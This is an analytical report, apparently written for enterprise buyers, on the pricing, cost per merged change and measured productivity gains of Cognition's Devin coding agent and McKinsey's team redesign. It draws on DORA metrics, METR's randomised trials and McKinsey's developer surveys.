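The comparison will also keep changing as cheap models improve. In late September, Cognition reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at low effort, scored 58.1% on FrontierCode 1.1 for 21 cents a task. In August, Fusion scored roughly five points higher but cost about seven times as much. A client that already has a cheap model this good has less to gain from combining models.

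### What Devin costs to use

Individuals can try Devin for free, or pay $20 a month for Pro or $200 for Max, according to Cognition's *Self-serve plans*. The Teams plan costs at least $80 a month and allows up to 100 members. A full seat costs $40 a month and includes a usage allowance. Flex seats are free, but all their usage draws on prepaid credits that the team shares.

Teams members can also run up to two SWE-2 sessions at a time at no charge. Automations and the review tool draw on the shared credits. Cognition says that when the credits run out, automations stop and the review tool only displays the changes, without using AI.

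Most of the alliance's clients will be too large for these plans and would buy Enterprise, whose price Cognition negotiates with each client. Cognition measures Enterprise usage in Agent Compute Units, according to Amplifying, a website that tracks AI products. A buyer can't compare a price per unit with another agent's price per token, so it should ask how many units the trial projects used for each change that people merged.

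Large clients get more control over spending. Teams administrators can cap each member's usage, but only Enterprise accounts can set budgets. In October Cognition added controls that allocate spending according to how efficiently each engineer uses Devin, arguing that a uniform cap holds back the best users. Cognition says that in September it made all Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient. If that means 40% more work per dollar, the cost of a given task fell by at most 29%.

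Shao reports that a client can also give each Devin Bot its own budget and judge the spending against the Bot's results. This matters more for a Bot than for an ordinary session because a Bot can keep starting new work for weeks. But the budget doesn't cover the time people spend checking that work. If each pull request cost $10 in model usage, a Bot with a $500 budget could produce 50 of them. Reviewing them at an hour each would take an engineer more than a week.

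### The cost of a merged change

The figure a client most needs combines the bill for the models with the time of its own reviewers:

cost per merged change = (model cost + review cost) ÷ share of changes merged

The division is necessary because the client also pays for changes it rejects. The formula assumes that people review each rejected change once and then drop it.

In a hypothetical example, each change costs $10 in model usage and takes an hour to review. An engineer who earns $85,000 for 2,080 hours of work a year costs about $40.90 an hour. If people merge 70% of the changes, close to the 67% that Cognition reported in 2025, 100 changes cost $5,090, or about $73 for each of the 70 merged.

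| What changes | Model cost | Review cost | Share merged | Cost per merged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $40.90 | 70% | $73 |
| Models cost 60% less | $4 | $40.90 | 70% | $64 |
| People merge more of the work | $10 | $40.90 | 80% | $64 |
| Models are free | $0 | $40.90 | 70% | $58 |
| Review takes 45 minutes | $10 | $30.68 | 70% | $58 |

Cutting the model cost by 60% lowers the total by only about 12%, because review accounts for four-fifths of the spending. Raising the merged share to 80%, perhaps by choosing better tasks or writing clearer instructions, saves about the same amount. Cutting 15 minutes from each review saves as much as getting the models for free.

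A cheaper model can also cost more overall if its work is worse. In this example, using models that are 60% cheaper saves nothing once the share of work that gets merged falls from 70% to about 62%. A smaller drop is enough to cancel the saving if reviewers need longer to find the mistakes.

Model costs matter more for long jobs. If a code change used $200 of models and still needed only an hour of review, cutting the model cost by 60% would halve the total, from about $344 to $173. Cognition's claim therefore matters most to clients that give Devin long, expensive tasks whose results are quick to check.

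Real costs will usually be higher than the formula's result. Reviewers often send a change back for correction, which adds both model use and review time. If they abandon the change instead, somebody may still have to do the work by hand. Salary also leaves out benefits, taxes and office costs, so an hour of review costs an employer more than $40.90.

### AI bills in 2026

Many buyers worry about the model bill because it has been hard to predict. Most enterprises are exceeding their AI budgets, according to a September McKinsey report described in *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results* (Gross, 2026). McKinsey sells help with this problem, but Uber's chief technology officer also said that spending had exceeded his planned AI budget as employees made more use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Cognition Raises $1 Billion to Expand AI-Powered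 Software Engineer* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Unlike a fixed licence fee, a token bill grows with every task, so companies that urge their staff to use AI can overspend when staff comply. About a fifth of organisations now limit their use of AI because of cost.

McKinsey estimates that AI spending can reach 20% of labour costs. For the engineer in the example, that would be $17,000 a year, or 1,700 changes at $10 each. Reviewing each change for an hour would take 1,700 of the engineer's 2,080 working hours. A company with bills that high is probably paying much more than $10 per change, reviewing much less thoroughly, or buying a lot of AI work that never reaches a reviewer.

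## Measuring cost, speed and quality before and after

A company can calculate exactly what it spent on Devin, but to know whether it saved money, it also needs to know what the same work would have cost without Devin, which nobody can observe. The baseline that McKinsey promises can stand in for that figure only if cost, speed and quality would have stayed much the same without Devin.

### What a baseline contains

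Many software companies take their definitions from DORA, a Google research programme unrelated to the EU law of the same name. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) describes five measures of how quickly and safely a team delivers software. The table adapts four of them to the insurer's claims application and adds cost, which is not on DORA's list. The figures are hypothetical and cover the six months before the insurer starts using Devin.

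| Measure | How to calculate it | Claims application |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to release | Days from opening a ticket until staff can use the change (median) | 30 days |
| Release frequency | Releases per month | 4 |
| Share of changes that fail | Releases needing an urgent fix or reversal, divided by all releases | 3 of 24, or 12.5% |
| Time to repair | Hours from a failed release to recovery (median) | 6 hours |
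| Cost per delivered change | All engineering costs divided by changes released | $600,000 ÷ 120 = $5,000 |

DORA's remaining measure is the share of releases that are unplanned and fix a problem in the live system. DORA added it in 2024 to track how much work teams have to redo.

Most of the data already exists. Jira holds request dates, the release system and incident log record releases and failures, and the finance department has the payroll and supplier bills. Harvey suggests that a team can begin with a short questionnaire instead of paying to connect these systems. That is reasonable for a team trying to improve, but a company that will judge a large contract by the results needs the records.

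DORA's version of the speed measure starts when a programmer saves a change to the shared history, so it leaves out the time spent writing the code. Suppose Devin cuts the writing from ten days to one, but the finished change still waits two weeks for approval. DORA's figure would stay at two weeks, although the claims staff got their change nine days sooner. A client should record the total time, including the writing, as well as DORA's figure, which shows whether work is piling up in review.

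Failure rates also need careful interpretation when output grows. If a company doubles its releases from 100 to 200 a month and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, failures rise from 5 to 12 a month. In a sample calculation by Google's DORA programme, a rise from 5% to 6% costs a company $344,000 in downtime, InfoQ (2026) reports. DORA's surveys suggest that this is a realistic worry, as AI increases the flow of changes but often reduces stability, according to Harvey (2025) in *DORA 2025*.

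Harvey also advises measuring one application at a time, since a mobile app and a mainframe system have little in common. A company-wide average can improve simply because the company did more work on its easy applications that year.

### Licences, prompts and lines of code

Relyea and colleagues observe that many companies instead count AI licences, daily users, prompts or the share of code that AI wrote. These numbers are easy to collect and can show a manager whether anyone uses the tool, but they rise just as readily when people use it badly.

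In Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), the number of lines changed explained only about a quarter of the variation in users' estimates of how long a task would have taken by hand. Line counts miss the hours of investigation that can precede a two-line repair, and a mechanical edit can inflate them by thousands in an afternoon.

Merged pull requests are closer to finished work, but a team can still inflate the count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. Engineers there could meet that goal by splitting every change in two. Splitting changes would also lower the cost per delivered change in the table, so the insurer should compare changes of a similar kind and size, or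 whole projects.

### The 2023 dispute over measuring programmers

McKinsey has been through an argument about measurement before. In August 2023, McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* proposed combining DORA's measures with SPACE, a framework from GitHub and Microsoft Research that also covers developers' well-being and collaboration. McKinsey then added four measures of its own:

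- the share of time that developers spend coding, building and testing, which it said top technology companies try to raise to as much as 70%
- a survey score that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers
- "contribution analysis", which uses data from tools such as Jira and a proprietary algorithm to assess what each person adds to the team's work
- a score for the skills of the company's developers

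McKinsey said nearly 20 companies had adopted the approach, with early results that included 20 to 30% fewer defects reported by customers.

Two weeks later Gergely Orosz and Kent Beck, in *Measuring developer productivity?*, called the thinking behind the proposal "absurdly naive". Orosz writes a newsletter for software engineers, and Beck created extreme programming, an influential way of organising software teams. They divided engineering into effort (such as planning and coding), output (such as code), outcome (a change in what customers do) and impact (such as revenue). Effort and output are the easiest to measure and to game, and nearly all of McKinsey's additions measured one of the two. Profit is hard to game, but nobody can tell how much of it each programmer earned.

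Beck had watched this happen at Facebook. For about a year, surveys of developers gave useful feedback. Then the company condensed the answers into a score, which began to appear in performance reviews, and a manager's score became the average of their staff's. Eventually, managers offered good reviews in exchange for top survey marks, and directors cut teams with low scores. Orosz added a milder case from Uber, where engineers began submitting far more changes after the company introduced a dashboard of engineering statistics. The amount of code hardly changed, but the bill for automated testing rose.

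Orosz and Beck accepted that executives had a fair question. A sales director can say how far the team missed its target and why, but engineering leaders often can't. They suggested asking each team to deliver something to customers at least once a week and to commit to a business result.

Other critics objected to the focus on individuals, as LeadDev's *What McKinsey got wrong about developer productivity* (2023) recounts. McKinsey had praised a company for moving its best developers from design sessions back to coding. The consultant Dan Terhorst-North replied that such developers are valuable because they make others better. McKinsey's article was more careful than some of the criticism implied, since it warned against counting lines of code and relying on a single measure. McKinsey declined to comment to LeadDev.

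The firm's later advice is closer to what its critics wanted. McKinsey's *Unlocking the value of AI in software development* recommends measuring results such as faster delivery, better releases and customer satisfaction, and connecting data from planning tools, code repositories and AI usage logs. It calls the share of code written by AI a weak measure and warns against judging individuals on results they cannot fully control.

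McKinsey still favours tying AI goals to performance reviews, and Relyea and colleagues describe with approval a bank that wrote speed and output targets into its teams' objectives. The Facebook scores went wrong at a similar step. A client could reduce the risk by agreeing with McKinsey at the start that nobody will use the baseline to rate or dismiss staff. The client should also leave out contribution analysis, which makes even less sense now that programmers can raise their counts by handing Devin more small tasks. Milin Desai, chief executive of the software company Sentry, predicted in Runtime's *Some businesses want to rank developers like salespeople* that companies with such metrics would use AI to automate gaming them.

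### Why self-reports mislead

Controlled experiments show why it is risky to rely on programmers' own estimates of how much time they save, although asking them would be much simpler. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets a tool, or which tasks they may use it for, so that other differences should even out.

The first such trials tested coding assistants and found large gains. In one by GitHub, 95 developers wrote a small web server, and those using its Copilot assistant finished about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that McKinsey found roughly similar time savings on individual tasks in a laboratory study of more than 40 of its own developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports a smaller average gain in ordinary work, 26%, from a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with the gains concentrated among junior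 staff.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, then studied 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. They worked on 246 real tasks in their own projects, which they knew well. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When the developers used AI, they mostly worked in the Cursor editor. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

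The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown no longer applies. The misjudgement is still relevant because it came from the people as much as from the software. Waiting for an agent may feel like less work than typing, even when it takes longer. McKinsey's 2026 survey also relies on self-reported productivity.

### METR's follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

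METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Such a task would have shown a 90% time saving, so leaving it out lowered the average.

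The measurements had also become less reliable. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once, and could no longer say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. This raised METR's overall estimate of time saved from about 6% to 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains. METR concluded in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but that its data gave very little evidence of how much. Neither trial measured Devin as Cognition sells it in late 2026. Time saved on one person's tasks may also be lost before release if the changes then wait for review.

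### Cognition's estimate of the hours saved

Cognition measures Devin's output with an AI agent that reads the record of each completed session, decides whether the session produced anything useful and estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. A session that led to pull requests counts only if at least one of them was merged.

Cognition checked the estimates against those of 126 users, who judged 258 sessions. About half of the agent's estimates were within a factor of two of the users'. The agent's first estimates were consistently lower than the users', so Cognition corrects them with a formula:

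h = 2.28 × m^0.923

Here m is the agent's estimate in hours and h is the corrected figure. An estimate of 4 hours becomes 8.2.

Cognition calls the result conservative, because the users' total was still 1.4 times as high. But the users were also guessing, and METR's developers were badly wrong about work they had just done themselves. Some of the users gave their estimates in interviews with Cognition, which lists that as a possible source of bias. METR (2026) tried a similar method on seven of its staff and warned that the method probably overstated the savings, partly because people are quicker than the average engineer at work they specialise in.

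The estimate also doesn't subtract the time engineers spend working with Devin. If Devin does four hours' worth of work, but an engineer spends one hour explaining the task and another reviewing the result, the client saves only two hours. Faults that appear after the merge don't reduce the estimate either. Wu (2026), in *AI should earn its keep*, explains that Cognition nevertheless uses the estimate to decide whether it owes a client anything under its AI Productivity Guarantee. A client should therefore base its baseline on its own records and use Cognition's estimate as a supplement.

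### How a 50% saving becomes 17%

Suppose a bank estimates that replacing an internal reporting system will take 12 months. With a coding agent, the team finishes in 6, and the bank announces a 50% saving.

Similar projects in its records took 9 months on average, so the original estimate was too high. Compared with those projects, the saving is 33%. After the release, the team spends another month and a half fixing faults that the tests missed, which brings the total to 7.5 months and reduces the saving to 17%.

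| Compared with | Time with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate of 12 months | 6 months | 50% |
| Similar projects, 9 months | 6 months | 33% |
| Similar projects, 9 months | 7.5 months, including repairs | 17% |

The last row is a fair comparison only if the 9 months also include repairs. If each older project needed another month of repairs that nobody counted, 7.5 months should be compared with 10, and the saving is 25%.

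Finishing sooner doesn't always cost less, either. Five people working for 9 months use 45 months of labour, and the same five working for 7.5 months use 37.5. If the models and consultants cost as much as another 10 months of labour, the faster project costs about 6% more. The bank might still be happy to pay more to finish earlier, but it should know that it is doing so.

Companies often report savings against an estimate because they have no other figure. In the announcement published by Business News This Week, for instance, the baseline for a Mercedes-Benz project is the eight months the company had originally planned.

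### Testing the gains when McKinsey also picks the projects

Choosing projects well is part of what the client pays McKinsey for, but it makes the results harder to interpret, even if everyone is honest. Projects with inflated estimates look like the best opportunities. If the client expects a project to take 12 months but it would really take 9, it will show a 25% saving even without the agent. The chosen teams may also have clearer tests, keener managers and better engineers than the rest of the company, so their results may not carry over to later projects.

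A staggered rollout would help separate the programme's effect from other changes. Suppose McKinsey and the client choose twelve suitable teams and draw lots for the order, with four starting in January, four in April and four in July. The teams still waiting serve as a comparison. If the time from request to release falls from 30 days to 20 in the first group and from 30 to 26 among the waiting teams, the programme has probably saved six days. The other four came from something that affected every team, such as a quicker approval process. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that researchers have applied this calculation, called difference in differences, to open-source projects that adopted Cursor.

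The design also avoids much of METR's trouble with recruitment, because the waiting teams can keep the AI tools they already use. The client then learns what Devin and McKinsey add to those tools. With only twelve teams, one unusual project can still distort the result, so a company with thousands of programmers should include more teams.

Some companies cannot choose at random which teams use Devin first, perhaps because they have to migrate one system before a support contract ends. They can instead compare the first teams with others that have similar software, staffing and past speed. This evidence is weaker, since a team that volunteers to go first may have been improving anyway.

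The client should also write down the measures before work starts, including what counts as a failed release and when measurement ends. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever number improved most. DORA (2026) expects productivity to dip at first while people adapt to AI, so a six-week trial could lead the client to reject a useful tool. A trial that ends on the day of release would also miss any later repairs. A year would usually be long enough to cover both the dip and the repairs, with interim results each quarter because the models will change during that time.

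Someone other than the two sellers should then do the calculation. This could be the client's internal auditors or another firm on a fixed fee, as long as they can see the original tickets, release logs and bills. On a small contract, the client's finance department would probably be enough. McKinsey could still help collect the data.

A large client could also give some teams Devin alone and others Devin with McKinsey's redesign. If both groups improved equally, the client could roll out Devin to everyone else without paying for the redesign.

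## Redesigning teams around coding agents

McKinsey's redesign is worth paying for only if a company's way of working limits the gains from a coding agent more than the agent itself does, as Relyea and colleagues argue.

### Why faster coding has a limited effect

Coding takes up only part of the time between a request and a release. The rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing, getting approval and waiting. If coding takes a share p of the total and an agent makes it s times as fast, the new total, as a share of the old one, is:

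new time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

If coding takes 25% of the time, doubling its speed cuts the total by 12.5%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about speeding up one part of a computer's work.

At the insurer, a change to the claims application takes 30 days from request to release. Suppose coding takes up 7.5 of them.

| What changes | Coding | Other steps | Total | Time saved |
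|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 days | 22.5 days | 30 days | none |
| Coding is twice as fast | 3.75 days | 22.5 days | 26.25 days | 12.5% |
| Coding is instant | 0 days | 22.5 days | 22.5 days | 25% |
| Other steps take a third less time | 7.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days | 25% |
| Coding is twice as fast and other steps take a third less time | 3.75 days | 15 days | 18.75 days | 37.5% |

Even if coding took no time, the insurer would save only a quarter of the 30 days. To halve the total, it would have to cut at least 7.5 days from the other steps.

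Cognition itself puts coding even lower, at 20% of the development cycle, according to *AIコーディングで人月モデル崩壊*, an @IT interview with the head of Cognition's Japanese business. At that share, doubling the speed of coding saves only 10% of the total time. The executive said the new bottlenecks are the work before coding, such as settling the requirements, and the checking afterwards.

A company could also use Devin to make more changes at once instead of finishing each one sooner. But if its reviewers can handle 20 changes a week and Devin produces 40, the company still merges 20 a week at most, and after four weeks 80 changes are waiting for review.

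The formula holds only if the other steps take as long as before. Agents can shorten those steps too, for instance by writing tests, but can also lengthen them. Four extra days of review would more than offset the 3.75 days the insurer saved by doubling its coding speed.

A company that wants to double its output therefore has to change more than how it writes code, though not necessarily in the ways McKinsey recommends.

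### The changes McKinsey recommends

McKinsey advises clients to start with a few valuable workflows and map each one from the event that triggers it to the final result. For the insurer, one workflow might start with a change in the law and end with an updated claims application. The map would include every decision, handoff and approval in between. The insurer would then decide which steps people should lead and which it can give to agents.

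Requirements have to become more precise. An experienced programmer who reads "handle late claims better" will ask a colleague what that means, but an agent may build something plausible and wrong. A testable version might be "Flag any claim that arrives more than 90 days after the accident, leave the payment calculation alone, and show that last year's claims produce the same payments as before." By McKinsey's standard, a requirement is good enough if an agent can return something close to finished from it and a reviewer can judge the result without a follow-up conversation. This is probably the easiest of McKinsey's proposals to try, since one team can do it without reorganising anything.

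Teams also become smaller. In the organisations of McKinsey's top accelerators, 79% of respondents said their teams had shrunk after AI arrived, and the median team went from about ten people to seven. McKinsey recommends teams of two to four people working alongside agents. Nearly 20% of the top accelerators at director level and above already work in teams of one to four, but that is only eight or nine respondents.

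Small teams are meant to reduce the time people spend coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, seven form 21, and four form six. But in a team of two, each person has to review everything the other requests, and nobody can do it when one of them is on holiday. An EU bank that needs independent approval for its changes might have to bring in a reviewer from another team, which would restore one of the handoffs the redesign was supposed to remove.

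Smaller teams don't have to mean fewer staff, because a company can form more teams. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's broader annual survey of 1,719 participants across many industries. Only 14% of respondents whose organisations use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce in the past year, although 32% had expected that a year earlier. For the coming year, 39% expect a reduction.

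McKinsey expects jobs to become broader, with product managers and designers merging into "definers", who decide what to build, and "builders" combining development, testing and operations. Agents also get job descriptions, which limit what they may do and specify when they must ask a person. One global technology company used this pattern to replace teams of eight to ten with teams of four to six. McKinsey reports that the teams' capacity roughly doubled and their development cycles became 50 to 80% shorter.

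To keep up with the extra code, McKinsey wants agents to write tests, scan for security faults and check the code against the requirements. Managers would decide in advance which faults agents may fix alone, which need an expert and which should stop a release. Changes to regulated data, security or anything customers see would still go to a named person. McKinsey says a convenience retailer that built such checks into its release process became up to 30% faster and spent half as much effort fixing defects.

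A company with many agents also needs shared controls over them, which McKinsey calls AI Ops. These cover what each agent may access, what it has done and how much it has spent. Without them, every team makes up its own rules. Devin has many of these controls, but a company that also uses other agents would need a system that covers them all.

McKinsey's last recommendation is coaching. It wants experienced AI engineers to work inside teams until habits change, and managers to set aside time for practice. About 38% of respondents said a lack of time to learn and experiment was a barrier. Embedded coaching was about 30% more common in organisations with the largest gains than in those with the smallest. Clients may not need consultants for this, since a global bank that McKinsey praises used its own senior engineers as trainers.

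Some of McKinsey's suggested signs of progress measure only how closely a client has followed its advice. They include new job descriptions for at least 70% of roles, teams of two to four, and planning cycles of two days instead of two weeks. A company could meet all three without producing better software. McKinsey also suggests every team track results such as quality and speed, and a client should give those results much more weight.

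### What the 334 respondents reported

In May 2026, McKinsey surveyed 334 people in product and engineering jobs in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. McKinsey calls them leaders, but only 173 were directors or more senior, according to Relyea and colleagues.

The main result is that a quarter of those 173 people, about 43, said more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity with AI. Another 30% said team productivity had fallen. Even if McKinsey had chosen the 173 at random, each percentage would have a margin of error of six or seven points.

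Press accounts make a much stronger claim than the survey does. Dina writes that AI more than doubled productivity in the top quarter of organisations, and Gross also treats the respondents as companies. But several respondents may work for the same company, and a respondent can count as a top accelerator after seeing the gain in only some teams. Suppose a company has 100 equal teams, of which 26 double their output and 74 stay the same. Its manager counts as a top accelerator, although the company's output has risen by 26%.

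If every respondent had the same number of teams, the result would mean only that at least about 6% of all teams (a quarter of a quarter) had doubled their productivity. The true share may be higher, since other respondents could also have a few such teams.

The average gain was far smaller than a doubling. Respondents reported average time savings of 11.8% across all the activities in the survey, which would let a team do about 13% more work in the same hours. The survey's 198 developers had a similar overall gain of 13.4%, with about four-fifths of them gaining around 3% on average and the top fifth gaining 55%. The survey had 334 respondents, so at least 37 of these developers must also be among the 173 senior respondents.

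Quality improved less than speed. Respondents reported 6.2% less rework, meaning work that a team has to do again. In development activities alone, they reported 11.2% time savings and 6.8% less rework. McKinsey's article describes the gap between speed and quality as even wider in development, but its figures show a narrower gap there of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.6 overall.

McKinsey also describes the most successful teams as moving from routine execution to strategic work. In the organisations that accelerated most, developers spent 19% less time on execution and 6% less on strategic activities. For product managers, the reductions were 24% and 18%. Both groups therefore spent less time on strategic work, although it became a larger share of the time that remained.

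McKinsey's most direct evidence for redesign is a comparison of three kinds of organisation.

| What the organisation did | McKinsey's name | Share that were top accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Used some AI tools outside its main workflows | Experimenters | 17% |
| Built AI into its workflows but kept the same roles and ways of working | Adopters | 27% |
| Built AI into its workflows and redesigned roles and work | Transformers | 40% |

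The pattern fits McKinsey's argument, but 60% of the transformers still fell short, and 17% of the experimenters succeeded with hardly any redesign. The samples are also small. If the 173 senior respondents were split evenly among the three groups, the 13-point gap between adopters and transformers would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With all 334 respondents, the margin would be about 12 points, just under the gap.

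### The $0.8 trillion estimate

Relyea and colleagues estimate that if the bottom four-fifths of software engineers caught up with the top fifth, the gain would be worth about $0.8 trillion. They assume that the world has about 30 million software engineers, who cost their employers an average of $85,000 a year each. At that average, the bottom four-fifths, or 24 million engineers, cost $2.04 trillion a year.

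Raising their gain from 3% to 55% adds 52 percentage points. The simplest calculation multiplies the two:

$2.04 trillion × 0.52 = $1.06 trillion

This is the value of the extra work if every additional piece of software is worth as much as it now costs to make. A more cautious calculation keeps output the same and counts the labour that companies no longer need. An engineer who now produces 1.03 units of work would produce 1.55, so the same output takes 1.03 ÷ 1.55, or about 66%, of the labour:

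$2.04 trillion × (1 − 1.03 ÷ 1.55) = $0.68 trillion

McKinsey's figure lies between the two results and matches neither, so it must depend on some further assumption or adjustment.

The inputs are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The 55% is an average from the top fifth of 198 developers, or about 40 people. Ranking developers by the gains they report will always put large gains at the top, partly because some overestimated their gains. Others may have unusually suitable work, such as new applications with good tests, which a programmer maintaining a forty-year-old claims system can't simply copy.

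The estimate also leaves out the cost of AI. McKinsey's upper limit for AI spending is 20% of labour costs, which would be $0.41 trillion for these 24 million engineers. That would reduce the saving from $0.68 trillion to about $0.28 trillion. The estimate illustrates how even modest improvements add up across a large profession, but a client can't use it to forecast its own savings.

### Whether redesign causes the gains

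Companies that redesigned their work may have been better at making software to begin with. Clean code, reliable tests and capable managers make a redesign easier and also help an agent. Early success with AI could also have persuaded managers to reorganise, rather than resulted from the reorganisation. A single survey can't separate these explanations. McKinsey also found that organisations that redesigned their processes before adding AI were more than twice as likely to report gains above 20%. Because these organisations redesigned first, early success is a less likely explanation, but they may still have been better run.

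The answers also depend on respondents' own judgement of productivity, which METR's trials showed can be badly wrong. A manager who has just put a team through a long reorganisation has another reason to believe it worked.

McKinsey's most detailed example is its project with Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. Three teams used agents for everything from market research to testing. They introduced standard templates for requirements and a regular hour for experiments. One chain of agents could take a bug report from a chat channel, create a ticket, clarify the requirements and draft a pull request.

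In the survey article, McKinsey reports that the time to complete a pull request fell by a factor of 3.4 and that the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 2.2. McKinsey's longer account of the same project gives both figures as "up to" those amounts, so they are probably the best results, not the average. Team members estimated that they had become 50 to 80% more productive at building software. McKinsey acknowledges that not all the improvements came from the pilot alone. Sonar already had widespread AI use and well-organised code, and the three teams were front-runners, so a bank with old systems should expect a slower start.

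The global bank that trained its own staff is more like the alliance's likely clients. It gained 10 to 15% from an early coding assistant, then 40 to 80% after it reorganised teams around agents. But the bank changed its tools as well as its teams, so much of the improvement could have come from the agents rather than the reorganisation.

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed a larger sample, although they too work for McKinsey and rely on self-reports. 80% of respondents who use AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The gap could mean that companies fail to turn individual gains into money. Some of those gains may also be imaginary, or companies may be using them for improvements that have not yet affected profit.

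In the same survey, 92 respondents said that AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of these high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. The share of respondents with redesigned workflows who were high performers gives a better idea of a client's chances. It was about 16% (roughly 67 of 424), compared with about 2% among those who had not redesigned workflows.

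High performance was about seven times as common among organisations that had redesigned their workflows as among those that had not, but five out of six that had done so still did not achieve it. Over the past year, the share of high performers that had redesigned workflows rose from 55% to nearly 75%, while high performers remained about 6% of all respondents. Redesign may need more than a year to affect profit, or successful companies may redesign their workflows anyway.

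McKinsey has a commercial interest in the first explanation. Martin Harrysson, who co-wrote the survey article, also promotes the firm's alliance with Cursor in McKinsey's announcement of it. The survey is still worth considering, since McKinsey published its less flattering results too, but the firm's commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell the solution.

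### Evidence from outside McKinsey

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on AI use, so the study doesn't rely on anyone's memory or opinion. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier.

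In one study, AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%. Across all the tools in the study, including autonomous agents, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%.

The last comparison slightly overstates the loss. MIT Sloan notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents such as Devin. The 30% therefore seems to reflect only the earlier tools, which raised commits by 140%. A release can also contain more changes than before, so counting releases may miss some of the gain.

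The researchers explain the pattern by human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. If code and human work have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

output = (½ × c⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

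Here c is the amount of code and h is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more work or AI took over some of theirs.

This is good independent support for McKinsey's diagnosis that the steps after coding limit the gains. But Demirer and colleagues did not test whether smaller teams or new roles remove the bottleneck, and their data exclude software that companies build for internal use. At a bank, long approval procedures could mean that even more of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it.

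CircleCI (2026), whose software automatically builds and tests code, found the same wide gap between a few teams and the rest that McKinsey's respondents described. Its data covered more than 22,000 organisations. In September 2025, the busiest 5% of teams ran 13.4 of these automated processes a day, up from 6.8 a year earlier. The median team ran only 4% more, and the bottom quarter showed no measurable increase. More runs don't always mean more finished work, since an agent that fails a test five times triggers five runs. CircleCI also sells the automated testing that it presents as the answer. Still, it counted activity directly rather than relying on respondents' accounts.

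Extra output can also come from longer hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a study of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses measure engineering work. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests but also made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. McKinsey wants agents to work a "night shift" while people sleep, and a client should check whether its staff are working late to supervise them.

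Opinions about AI's benefits can change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that year, so the drop probably reflects different expectations, different respondents or more time spent correcting AI's work. A consultant who had only the earlier figure could have reached a much more optimistic conclusion. McKinsey's survey of 334 people has a similar limitation because it covers a single month.

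Google's DORA programme has studied software teams for over a decade. In Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), more than 80% of respondents believed AI had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement".

DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-organised teams and worsens the problems of badly organised ones. This agrees with McKinsey's view that the organisation matters. A company with unreliable tests may therefore need to fix them before giving Devin much work, whatever the size of its teams.

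The early dip in productivity that DORA expects lasts one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026) gives DORA's three reasons: people need time to learn, they have more code to check, and testing and approval can't yet handle the larger volume. Some of the 30% in McKinsey's survey who reported lower productivity may have been in this period.

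DORA has also identified seven conditions that improve the results of AI, based on about 5,000 responses. @IT's *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026) lists them:

- a clear policy on how staff may use AI
- well-organised internal data
- AI tools that can reach the company's documents and code
- reliable version control, so that teams can quickly undo a change
- small changes that people can review and test easily
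- a focus on what users need
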